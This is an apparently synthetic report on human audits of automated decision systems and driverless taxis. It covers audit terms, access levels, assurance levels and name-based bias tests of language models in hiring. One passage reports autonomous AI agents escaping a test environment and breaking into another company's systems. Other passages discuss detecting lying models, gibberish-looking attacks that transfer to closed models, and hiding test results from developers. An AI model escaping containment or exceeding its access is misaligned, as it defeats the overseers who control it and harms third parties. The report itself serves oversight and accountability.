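# Human Audits of Automated Decision Systems and Cyberphysical Systems

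## What an audit of an automated system is

An audit of an automated system is a systematic examination against stated criteria, carried out by people who did not build the system and ending in a reasoned conclusion. Automated systems fall into two broad families. Decision systems, such as hiring screens, social media feeds and language models, produce information, scores or decisions. Cyberphysical systems, such as driverless cars and industrial plant controllers, use software to sense and act on the physical world. People audit both because a job applicant, passenger or regulator usually cannot see how the system works, and the company that makes it has an interest in saying that it works well.

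In practice, people use the word "audit" more loosely than this. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, observed that almost any empirical study of an algorithm is now called an audit. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the literature on AI audits, adds that practices called audits often lack independent oversight.

### The parts of an audit

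*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), gives a full set of definitions. ISO wrote the guidelines for audits of management systems, the policies and processes an organisation uses to pursue its objectives, but allows other uses if the auditors have the competence the subject needs.

The auditee is the organisation whose system or practices the auditor examines. It must be an organisation, not a program, because only an organisation can open its records, answer questions and correct a fault. ISO defines the auditor as a person. Technical experts may advise the audit team on machine learning or braking systems, but they do not act as auditors. The audience is everyone who will rely on the result. ISO uses a narrower term, "audit client", for whoever requests the audit. The client and the audience can differ. For example,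 an employer may commission an audit of its hiring software, and applicants and courts may later rely on the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable AI models, uses the term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public believes an audit guarantees and the more limited job that auditors actually do.

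A criterion is the rule, threshold or claim against which the auditor compares the evidence. Evidence consists of records, statements of fact and other verifiable information. The result of the comparison is a finding, and the conclusion is the auditor's overall judgment of the findings, given the purpose of the audit. Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs through a screening program, which passes 300 of the men and 210 of the women. Those counts are evidence. A familiar criterion in hiring is the four-fifths rule, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The women's rate of 21% is 70% of the men's rate of 30%, so the auditor finds that the program does not meet the rule. To reach a conclusion, the auditor must still decide how far to trust the counts and how to weigh this finding against the others.

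*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit partly by its purpose. Under this definition, an audit must have a concrete, named target and aim at accountability, so that its result can inform consequential judgements about the technology. This excludes a study of a prototype that researchers trained for themselves. ISO's definition has no such condition, so a company may audit itself purely to improve.

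There is also disagreement about how much an audit covers. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" for examinations of the technology and "assurance" for those that also cover the surrounding processes, partly because "audit" sounds retrospective and punitive. For automated systems, it seems better to use "audit" for both, because an examination of the code alone would miss much of what produces the outcome. *Public Scrutiny of Automated Decisions*, by Rieke, Robinson and Bogen, points out that automated decisions emerge from a mix of human judgement, conventional software and statistical models, and that a system's purpose and policies often matter more than its technical details.

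### Tests, monitoring and human approval

Brundage and colleagues distinguish between evaluation, verification, assessment and audit. An evaluation measures or analyses some property of a system or the organisation that operates it. A verification confirms whether a specific claim is true. An assessment can include either or both. An audit is an assessment in which a qualified party works systematically through evidence to assure others that a claim is accurate or that a standard has been met. A test, such as braking a driverless taxi from 30 miles an hour on a wet track, is narrower than any of these. An audit can use that test once someone independent of the engineers has decided what stopping distance is too long and has reason to think the track resembles the streets where the taxi will drive.

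Routine monitoring runs all the time, and usually the operator does it. A dashboard of rejected applications per hour will show a sudden jump, but nobody has to reach a reasoned conclusion about it, and the people watching often answer for the system's performance themselves. (Continuous auditing, in which largely automated checks run between full audits and send exceptions to people, uses much of the same machinery.)

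A person who approves or overrides an automated system's individual decisions is an overseer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when its risks call for it. While an overseer acts on individual cases, an auditor judges the whole arrangement, including the overseers.

An incident in Austin, Texas, shows why an audit should include the people who oversee the system. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports preliminary findings from the US National Transportation Safety Board. According to those findings, a driverless taxi stopped on 12 January 2026 for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The taxi belonged to Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Its software sent a query to a remote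 worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly replied "No", and the taxi drove past the bus. An auditor would want to know how often remote workers make such mistakes and what they can see when they answer.

### Internal, customer and independent audits

ISO sorts audits by the auditor's relation to the organisation being audited. In an internal (first-party) audit, the organisation examines itself or has someone do it on its behalf. In a customer (second-party) audit, someone with an interest in the organisation examines it, such as an employer checking the vendor of its hiring software. In an independent (third-party) audit, a certification body, government agency or similar body examines it.

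Independence is still a matter of degree. ISO asks internal auditors to be independent of the function they audit where practicable, but acknowledges that small organisations may not be able to do this. Birhane and colleagues accept a team of company employees as auditors if the team is sufficiently separate from the engineers. Internal audits can improve a product before its release, but *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that outsiders do not find them credible, partly because companies seldom share the results.

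Papers disagree about which auditors are "internal". Birhane and colleagues use the term for any auditor who has a contract with the auditee. By that definition, the "independent auditors" that the European Union's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to hire are internal, while Verma and colleagues would count such an outside firm as external. Whether there is a contract affects both the auditor's independence and access to information. Auditors without one choose their own targets, but they struggle to obtain information and risk retaliation from the company. A contract can make information easier to get, but it often also means that the auditee selects and pays the auditor.

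### From scoping to follow-up

An audit begins before anyone examines the system. In ISO's sequence, the people in charge first settle the objectives, scope and criteria. The audit team then contacts the auditee and decides whether the audit is feasible, which for a hiring screen may depend on whether the employer kept the scores of the applicants it rejected. Birhane and colleagues add an earlier stage, "harms discovery", in which the auditor finds out who may be harmed and how, sometimes from the affected people. This stage is especially important for automated systems because there is often no existing criterion to audit them against. The EU's AI Act calls for audits of quality management, but *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* finds that the Act gives little guidance on where in a system to conduct them or which qualities they should cover.

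Auditors and vendors sometimes disagree about an audit's scope. Vecchione and colleagues describe how the American Civil Liberties Union ran Amazon's face recognition product on members of Congress and found that it wrongly matched 28 of them to mugshots. Amazon objected that the testers had ignored the 99% confidence threshold it recommended for public safety work. The testers had used 80%, the product's default. The two sides were describing different configurations, so they could both have been right about the numbers. Vecchione and colleagues argue that auditors should examine systems as they are actually used, not as they would ideally be used. An audit that only covered ideal use would probably be of little value to the people whose faces are scanned.

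Once the scope is fixed, the team reviews documents, plans and divides the work, holds an opening meeting with the auditee, and collects and verifies information. Because time and money are limited, the auditors normally examine only a sample of the available information. The sample affects the level of assurance, which is how much confidence the conclusion justifies. The auditors then draw up findings, reach a conclusion, hold a closing meeting and write a report. The report should record serious obstacles and any unresolved disagreements with the auditee.

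The last step is follow-up, in which somebody checks whether the auditee corrected what the auditors found. Waymo updated its vehicles' software in November 2025 and the next month announced a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles over problems with school buses. On 9 November 2026 the US road safety regulator opened a query into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents had occurred after it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. A recall query is a regulator's investigation and not an audit in ISO's sense, but an audit follow-up would also have to establish whether the correction had worked.

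### A hiring screen and a driverless taxi

The hiring screen and the taxi differ in ways that affect the whole audit, starting with how harm is identified. When a taxi hits a pedestrian, the harm is clear. A single rejected job application may be proper, since most applicants must fail. Rejections are harmful when they are made for a bad reason or form an unfair pattern, and people disagree about which patterns are unfair. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025) describes automated decision systems as narrow tools that make predictions from historical data. If past hiring was discriminatory, a program may accurately predict "success" by the old standard and still be unfair.

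Errors on the road are also easier to see than errors in hiring. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reported that Austin's school district had counted 20 illegal passes of its buses by Waymo's cars as of 1 December 2025. The district didn't need access to Waymo's software to count them. A job applicant whom a program wrongly screens out sees only a refusal, not the error behind it. The employer doesn't see the error either, because it never learns how that person would have done in the job.

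A screening program may sort thousands of people for one employer, so even a modest bias can be measurable. Serious errors by a driverless taxi are rare, which leaves auditors few to study. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million driverless miles through March 2026, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers had in the same areas. Quartz (2026) notes that the vehicles travel only on pre-mapped urban roads, so the comparison applies to those conditions. The school-bus violations happened during the same period, so a system with a good average record can still repeat a specific fault.

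Records also make the taxi easier to audit than the hiring screen. The taxi's cameras film the road, and Waymo reports crashes to federal authorities. When one of its vehicles struck a child in Santa Monica, California, investigators had video from the vehicle and from a school's surveillance camera. For the hiring screen, the employer or the software vendor holds the applications and scores, if they were kept. An auditor must either get access to those records or create new evidence by submitting test applications.

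Automated decision systems and cyberphysical systems overlap, since a driverless taxi's software makes decisions too. But those decisions move the taxi, so the auditor also has to consider brakes, sensors and streets. The auditor often considers a safety case too, which is a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### Two lineages

Audits of decision systems grew largely out of field experiments on discrimination. Vecchione and colleagues trace these to the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic groups and researchers surveyed race relations in their own communities. No statutes protected civil rights yet, so the groups relied on persuasion and needed facts to support it. In the 1970s, the Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large audits in which real people searched for homes, which revealed discrimination against Black tenants and buyers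 across the country. Later researchers sent out fictitious résumés instead. In one well-known study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered over 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with sets of four résumés that varied systematically.

In the 2010s researchers increasingly turned these methods on software. *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021) describes the algorithm audit as repeatedly querying an algorithm and observing its output to infer its workings and effects. Some auditors use "sock puppets", programs that pose as users. Auditors do not need the auditee's permission, which is the approach's great strength, but they see only part of a process. Of more than 100 field experiments on racial discrimination in hiring, only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer; the rest stopped at the invitation to interview. An audit of a screening program has the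 same limit if it does not cover the interviews.

Audits of cyberphysical systems derive more from industrial inspection. The Manchester Steam Users Association, founded in 1854, employed engineers to inspect its members' boilers and is considered the first boiler inspection authority in Britain (Science Museum Group, *Manchester Steam Users Association*). Boiler explosions killed 617 people between 1864 and 1874. In Germany, a brewery explosion in 1865 led more than 20 entrepreneurs to found an inspection association, the origin of the first TÜV (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*). The American equivalent, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, followed in 1866. These inspectors came by invitation, looked inside the machine and told the owner what to repair.

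As electronics took over the protection of machinery, engineers developed functional safety, the discipline of checking whether automatic protections respond correctly and fail predictably. The International Electrotechnical Commission published the first edition of *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* in December 1998, and a version for road vehicles followed in 2011.

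### Why people do the auditing

Software can already do much of the work, such as sending queries and searching logs, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures wherever feasible. People still have to make judgments that measurement can't settle, such as whether 80% is the right threshold for a hiring screen, or whether a taxi's behaviour around school buses deserves more attention than its average crash rate. Physical systems also need on-site inspection. In one February in the nineteenth century, Hartford's inspectors made 180 visits, examined 84 boilers internally and tested 18 under hydraulic pressure, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*. A modern inspector may bring a camera or a robot, but must still decide where to look. Interviews matter because employees know things that aren't logged, such as a manager's pressure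 to approve a release early.

The remaining reason for using human auditors is accountability. An audit's audience needs someone who will answer for the conclusion, explain it to a court or a regulator, and could lose a licence or a reputation if it was careless. This would be true even if software became better than people at finding faults.

The rest of this report covers what makes an audit effective, so that it finds the faults that exist and leads someone to correct them; which methods exist, and which suit a hiring screen or a driverless taxi; and how an audit can keep up with a system that changes. A boiler corrodes slowly between inspections, but a software update can alter every taxi in a fleet within days. Metaxa and colleagues note that online algorithms often change without notice, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system may become misleading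 within days or weeks.

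## Scope, access and levels of assurance

An auditor can tell that a conclusion has gone out of date only if it was precise. "The screening program is fair" is too vague for any evidence to contradict it. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) surveyed audit programmes in other fields, from nursing homes to organic food, and found that nearly all had specific rules that helped set the audit's scope. Automated systems often have no such rules, so the auditor has to start from a concern.

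### From a concern to a claim

A checkable claim specifies a population, a measure, a threshold and a date. For the hiring screen, the population might be everyone who applied to one employer and whom the program scored. The measure might be the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the most selected group's rate, with the four-fifths rule's 80% as the threshold. The date fixes the period and the software version. The claim could then read: "From 1 January to 30 June 2026, version 4 of the program selected women who applied to this employer at no less than 80% of the rate for men." If this claim is false, application records can show it.

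The choice of population alone can reverse the answer. Suppose that the 2,000 applicants in the earlier example had applied for two kinds of job:

| | Men passed | Women passed | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office jobs | 273 of 700 (39%) | 144 of 400 (36%) | 92% |
| Warehouse jobs | 27 of 300 (9%) | 66 of 600 (11%) | 82% |
| All jobs | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 210 of 1,000 (21%) | 70% |

The program meets the four-fifths rule for each job but not for all jobs together, because most of the women applied for warehouse work, where the program passed few applicants of either sex. An auditor could reasonably report on each job separately, since applicants compete for a particular job. But if the employer's advertisements steered women towards warehouse work, the combined figure would be more revealing.

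The result of an audit also depends on whether it compares groups by ratio or by difference. Computer scientists often use the difference. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) defines the "fairness gap" as the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. Selection rates of 30% and 21% differ by nine points, as do rates of 90% and 81%. But the ratio is 70% for the first pair and 90% for the second, so only the first falls below four-fifths.

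The 80% threshold comes from US federal guidelines of 1978. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), an impact ratio below 80% generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Raghavan and Kim, in an article on the rule's limitations, observe that many efforts to make models fair refer to it as a measure of compliance with discrimination law. Meeting the threshold does not guarantee compliance, however, and its official status is now in doubt. National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) reports that the US employment discrimination agency moved in October 2026 to withdraw the interpretive parts of its guidelines, with a projected effective date of January 2027. Employers would still be liable under the Civil Rights Act. An auditor could still use 80%, but would have to justify choosing it. A separate proposal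 would end the guidelines' requirement to keep data on applicants by race, sex and ethnicity. Some state and local requirements would remain, but elsewhere an auditor might have no records from which to calculate the ratio.

The question "Is it safe?" must also be turned into a specific claim that an auditor can test. For a driverless taxi, the auditor has to settle which streets, weather and software release the claim covers, how to count failures to stop for a school bus, and how many failures are too many.

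### Component, system or organisation

The auditor must also choose the unit of audit. In hiring, this could be the scoring model, the whole selection process including the recruiters, or the organisation that runs it. Suppose the interviewers then hire 30 of the 300 men who passed the screen and 27 of the 210 women. The final selection rates are 3.0% and 2.7%, so the whole process has an impact ratio of 90%, compared with 70% for the screen alone. Both figures are correct, but the women whom the screen rejected might care more about the 70%. Federal agencies can also ask an employer to evaluate a single component in certain circumstances, for instance where courts have held that a requirement such as a minimum height is not job related.

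Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion about the whole drawn from one part, and they describe several ways this can happen at companies that build the most capable AI models. An auditor may examine the flagship product but not a riskier internal model. Someone may relax a filter or connect a new tool after the test, so that the tested configuration is no longer in use. A model that refuses harmful requests in a single chat may still contribute to harm inside a larger program that chains many steps together. A company may protect its public service well but leave the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, exposed to thieves who could then run the model without its safeguards. In each case, the finding can be true of the part and still not support a conclusion about the company as a whole.

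Aviation has long experience of faults that arise from interactions between a system's parts. Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. According to *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Boeing had updated and deployed the control software without adequately reviewing how it fitted into the aircraft, and pilots lacked training in countering its errors. A test of the software alone would not have revealed the gap in pilots' training.

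The same review, published in August 2026, screened 4,259 documents for AI audits that examine how parts work together, and kept 58. It found that these audits look for faults in three places. The first is between components of one system, where an interface might garble patient records on their way to a diagnostic model. The second is between a system and its surroundings, for example in how doctors use its recommendations when deciding whom to treat first. The third is between AI systems, where one can pass errors to another, as when a language model summarises records for a separate program that predicts risk.

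The results suggest that auditors seldom test these connections well. Nearly two-thirds of the documents proposed an audit method instead of applying an existing one. Only 10.3% assessed whether the connecting parts were compatible, and only 6.9% assessed whether someone had clear authority over decisions. In one audit, the auditors claimed to examine systems for classifying melanoma but reported only measures of the model, such as its sensitivity (the share of true cases it catches). When one company's model fed another's product, the two rarely worked together on the audit. This is a serious gap for hiring, because a vendor may build its screening tool on a language model that it did not make and cannot inspect. The reviewers may have missed much industrial practice, because they excluded ISO standards and searched mainly academic databases, in late 2024.

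A narrow audit is still useful if the auditor states its limits. When Wilson and colleagues audited the hiring platform Pymetrics, they covered only one product and explained that they could not get access to its other tools. Access often determines scope in this way. Nearly three-quarters of the audits in the review were internal, and the reviewers suggest this is because insiders already have the access an audit needs.

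### What each kind of access can show

With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that this is the minimum for an informative audit because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system being audited, regardless of its internal workings. Black-box access suits questions about rates, such as what share of women a screening system passes or how often a chatbot gives medical advice. It also lets an auditor prove that a fault exists by triggering it.

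Black-box access does not let the auditor prove that a fault is absent. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt et al., 2024) points out that no finite number of queries can guarantee how a system will treat untried inputs, unless the auditor makes further assumptions. The auditor also cannot separate a model from the filters around it. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, the model may not know, or a filter may be blocking an answer the model would otherwise give. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds that when evaluators can use only the public version of a model, query caps may leave them with too few results for statistical significance.

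Partial internal access, often called grey-box access, lets the auditor see some of what happens between input and output. The auditor might see the probabilities a model gave to different answers, or its activations, which are the intermediate values it computes. Even raw scores are useful in auditing a hiring screen. Unlike a list of passes and rejections, they show whether the rejected women scored just below the cut-off or far below it, and the employer could fix those two problems in different ways. Brundage and colleagues want auditors with this access to develop statistical signatures of a model, to check that the version they tested is the version customers use. But partial access does not usually explain why a model learned a bad pattern, and the auditor may have to trust that the company supplied a representative sample.

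The term "grey-box" has no settled meaning. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for an investigator who has logs, prompts and records of an AI agent's actions but none of the model's internals. An audit report should therefore list exactly what the auditors could see.

White-box access allows the auditor to inspect the code, the weights and all internal states. The auditor can compute gradients, which show how a small change to an input would alter the result, and use them to find inputs that make the system fail. The auditor can also train the model a little further, which sometimes brings back abilities that the developer had tried to remove. White-box access can even provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users' politics. An auditor with black-box access could only collect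 conversations and look for flattery, whereas one with white-box access could check whether the model's internal states differ when a user claims to be conservative or liberal. If they do not differ, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics.

Researchers still cannot fully interpret large models, so an auditor with white-box access may be able to inspect all of a model's weights but understand few of them. The weights also contain no record of who uses the system, what the company knew at release, or whether the company is running another model elsewhere.

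For those questions the auditor needs documents, logs and interviews, which Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access. Training data can reveal where a bias came from. Earlier test results can show that engineers knew about a fault, and meeting minutes can show who decided to release the product anyway. Brundage and colleagues include staff interviews, user complaints and casual conversations with employees among the auditor's sources. In the school-bus incident in Austin, for example, only a record of the exchange with the remote worker could reveal the worker's mistake.

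Unlike tests, documents show what people intended or reported, so an auditor can read a flawless testing policy and still not know how the product will treat applicants.

### The case against black-box audits, and what followed

By January 2024, outside auditors of the leading AI models had, as far as the public knew, worked almost entirely with black-box access and brief summary documents. Google had told EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance, such as testing inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues disagreed in a paper that January. Part of their evidence was that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, then among the strongest models, had begun as white-box attacks on openly available models and were then tried on the closed ones. An auditor limited to hand-written queries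 would probably not have found these attacks, because their text often looked like gibberish.

Practice changed slowly. At the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators still had only black-box access, although a few government institutes had more. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to that of employees, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

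Researchers also began to measure how much access helps auditors. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors on three tasks, varying how far into a model each auditor had access, how many queries it could make, and how large it was.

In the first task, the artificial auditors estimated the fairness gap of 1,650 small classifiers. More access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. Raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, if the auditor was large enough to use them. More access probably helped little because a fairness gap is a difference between average outputs, so the outputs already contain the necessary information.

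The second task was to catch a dishonest developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the results on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Auditors that saw only the final yes-or-no answer stayed at about 0.5, however many queries they made. Access to the raw score and all the internal layers added about 0.19 on average, a clear improvement that would still leave many mistakes.

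The third task was to detect lies by four language models. The auditors averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the models' internals. They reached 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and that layer. But the skill transferred poorly to new kinds of lies. With full access and all the data, the auditors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on and only 0.67 on new kinds.

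These experiments suggest that the access an auditor needs depends on the question. An auditor who wants to know a hiring screen's impact ratio should probably ask for more application records before asking for the model's internals, but one who suspects that the vendor is supplying false outputs needs to see the internals. The classifiers in the first two tasks had only five input features, and the lies came from a benchmark, so the exact figures may not carry over to real audits. A better method might also yield more information from the same access.

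### The four AI Assurance Levels

People who rely on an audit need to know how much the auditor could have missed. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that build the most capable models. Each level gives auditors all the access of the level below, plus more. Brundage and colleagues also estimated costs, but described these estimates as very uncertain.

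| Level | Time and typical access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Estimated cost | Feasibility in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Feasible; early pilots done |
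| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial internal access; samples of logs; full safety cases; interviews across departments | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Expected in early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models; training data; authority to examine any process | Most concealment and corner-cutting; undisclosed major training runs | Compromised monitoring; collusion between several parties; tampered hardware supplies | Several million dollars a year | Very difficult at best; possibly early 2027 |
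| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs; checks on hardware; inspections at short notice by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Wholly new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Infeasible; possibly late 2027 |

The levels differ most in what the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1 the auditor mostly accepts the company's statements. A typical conclusion is that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, which is much weaker than a finding that it can't do so. At AAL-2 the auditor reproduces some of the company's own tests, but assumes that the sampled areas are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving the audit team. At AAL-3 the auditor still assumes that the monitoring equipment works and that at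 least one of the auditors is honest and competent. AAL-4 is based partly on arms control and is meant to be reliable even if the company cheats at every opportunity. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments might need it to verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for companies with highly capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of these companies. They counted the evaluation group METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. They wanted auditors to check fast-changing parts of a company more often than slow-changing ones.

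Evaluators often get less time than even AAL-1 assumes. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, was promised five business days to examine OpenAI's Astra model before release but got four, and had to narrow its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Four days would be short even for SecureBio's assessment, which was smaller than a full audit.

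The prices and access in the table suit companies with very large budgets, and few employers would pay $300,000 to audit a hiring screen. The reasoning about trust still applies to them. If an auditor correctly calculates an impact ratio from a spreadsheet that the vendor prepared, the level of assurance is low until someone has checked the spreadsheet against the original applications.

### Trade secrets, security and privacy

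Companies have legitimate reasons to resist deeper access. A model's weights may be the most valuable thing they own, and a competitor with a copy could offer the same product. Criminals could also run a leaked model without its safeguards. Logs contain users' conversations or job applicants' personal details, and privacy law may restrict who can see them. Export controls can prevent some foreign nationals from seeing certain information.

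These objections justify precautions more than refusing access. Raji and colleagues found that every audit system in their survey had some way for auditors to reach confidential information. Black-box access also carries risks. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used ordinary queries to extract training data and to train rival models on the answers. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass on secrets, since AI developers regularly recruit researchers from one another.

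One precaution is on-site review, where auditors work at the company and the weights never leave. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors, from about 80 countries, who examine nuclear facilities this way. Companies negotiating a merger similarly use "clean teams", whose members see confidential files but take no part in business decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. A company can also divide the work so that no auditor sees everything. Contracts add confidentiality duties, liability for leaks and professional penalties.

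Secure computing environments can allow much the same work from a distance. The auditor sends an analysis to the company's servers, which run it on the real model and return only the results. Under one proposal, auditors first develop their tests on a mock model and mock data, to which they have complete access. Deciding which results are safe to release is difficult, because some combinations of internal values could let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process for settling disputes over particular requests. The environment must also hide the tests from the company, which could otherwise prepare its next model to pass them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software called PySyft, with specialised secure hardware, to protect both sides. When Brundage and colleagues wrote, the two organisations had used it only on small systems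 that were not in commercial use.

Privacy is sometimes easier to protect because an auditor may not need to take the data away. For example, an auditor checking an impact ratio has to confirm each applicant's group and result, but does not need to keep names or résumés. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarise material too sensitive to share directly, although the auditor would then have to trust the summary.

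On-site access can still be too narrow. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Despite being on site, they had less freedom to test the model than a black-box auditor normally has.

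If a company refuses access without an adequate reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse conclusion, as standards for financial auditors already allow, with fair arbitration when the two sides disagree. A refusal does not prove that the system is faulty. Suppose an employer claims that its hiring screen meets the four-fifths rule but withholds the scores of rejected applicants. The auditor should report that the employer has not supported its claim, and name the records it refused to provide. The report should not say that there was "no evidence of bias", because the employer withheld the evidence that could have shown it.

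## Testing decision systems through their inputs and outputs

Auditors can test a decision system from the outside in four main ways. They can submit matched applications that differ in one trait, run simulated user accounts, collect data that real users donate, or analyse the decisions the system has already made. Invented applications and accounts let auditors control exactly what varies. Data from real people show what the system did in use, but make it harder to tell why.

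### Matched applications

An auditor submits two job applications that are identical except for one trait, such as the applicant's name. If one version does better across many pairs, that trait must be the reason.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 language models with paired job candidates. They took about 6,000 real US job postings and created four pairs of candidates for each. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Each model received one candidate at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview. They set the models to always give their most probable answer, so that two candidates in a pair would not get different answers by chance.

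Most pairs give no evidence about bias because both candidates get the same answer, so the analysis depends on the pairs that split. For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, 1,396 of 24,024 pairs split. The white-named candidate alone got a "yes" in 953 of them, and the Black-named candidate alone in 443. The difference of 510 pairs gave white names an advantage of 2.1 percentage points across all pairs. If names had no effect, the split pairs would divide about evenly, like coin tosses, and a result as lopsided as 953 to 443 would be extremely unlikely.

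None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results are not significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but the older generation consists of one model, so the evidence for a general reversal is weak. Still, the results show that an auditor can't assume the next version of a model will behave like the last. Among OpenAI's models, the gap went from 2.1 points in favour of white names in 2023 to 0.6 points in favour of Black names in 2024, and its 2026 model had no significant gap.

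The method needs a way to submit many applications and a believable signal of the trait. The choice of signal can change the result. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, sent three models 14.8 million requests for advice on health care, salaries and the law. They signalled the user's race through a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit statement. Names and earlier conversations usually produced little average difference in the advice given to Black and white users, but dialect and explicit statements often produced a difference. In legal advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, some signals led to more favourable answers for Black users and others to less favourable ones. An auditor who varies only names should therefore not present the result as a finding about race in general.

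The order in which a test lists candidates can also distort the result. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, asking for a score, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four candidates. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed an effect of the person's name after correction for multiple tests. But being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places on average, which is at least comparable to the largest effect of a name. An auditor who always lists one group first could mistake this order effect for bias in that group's favor.

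When the four candidates in a ranking were identical except for their names, the models always ranked them as tied. They also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby, so the ties were not evidence about race in particular. Vohra and Ravikiran avoided this problem by hiding the comparison among candidates of different quality and balancing the names across many rankings.

They also planted disparities of known size to test what their method could detect. It measured a planted gap of 0.50 places as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish gaps of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero, so the finding of no effect does not rule out small effects. In one check, rewording the instructions seemed to shift the result by 0.32 points against Black names, but the Black and white names had been attached to different applications. When they compared the same applications, the shift shrank to 0.01. Auditors should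 check that the groups still match in every subset they analyse.

### Simulated user accounts

A social media feed depends on what the user watched before, so the auditor has to simulate a user over time rather than submit an application form. The auditor creates accounts that differ in one trait, gives them the same interests, runs them at the same time and records what the platform recommends.

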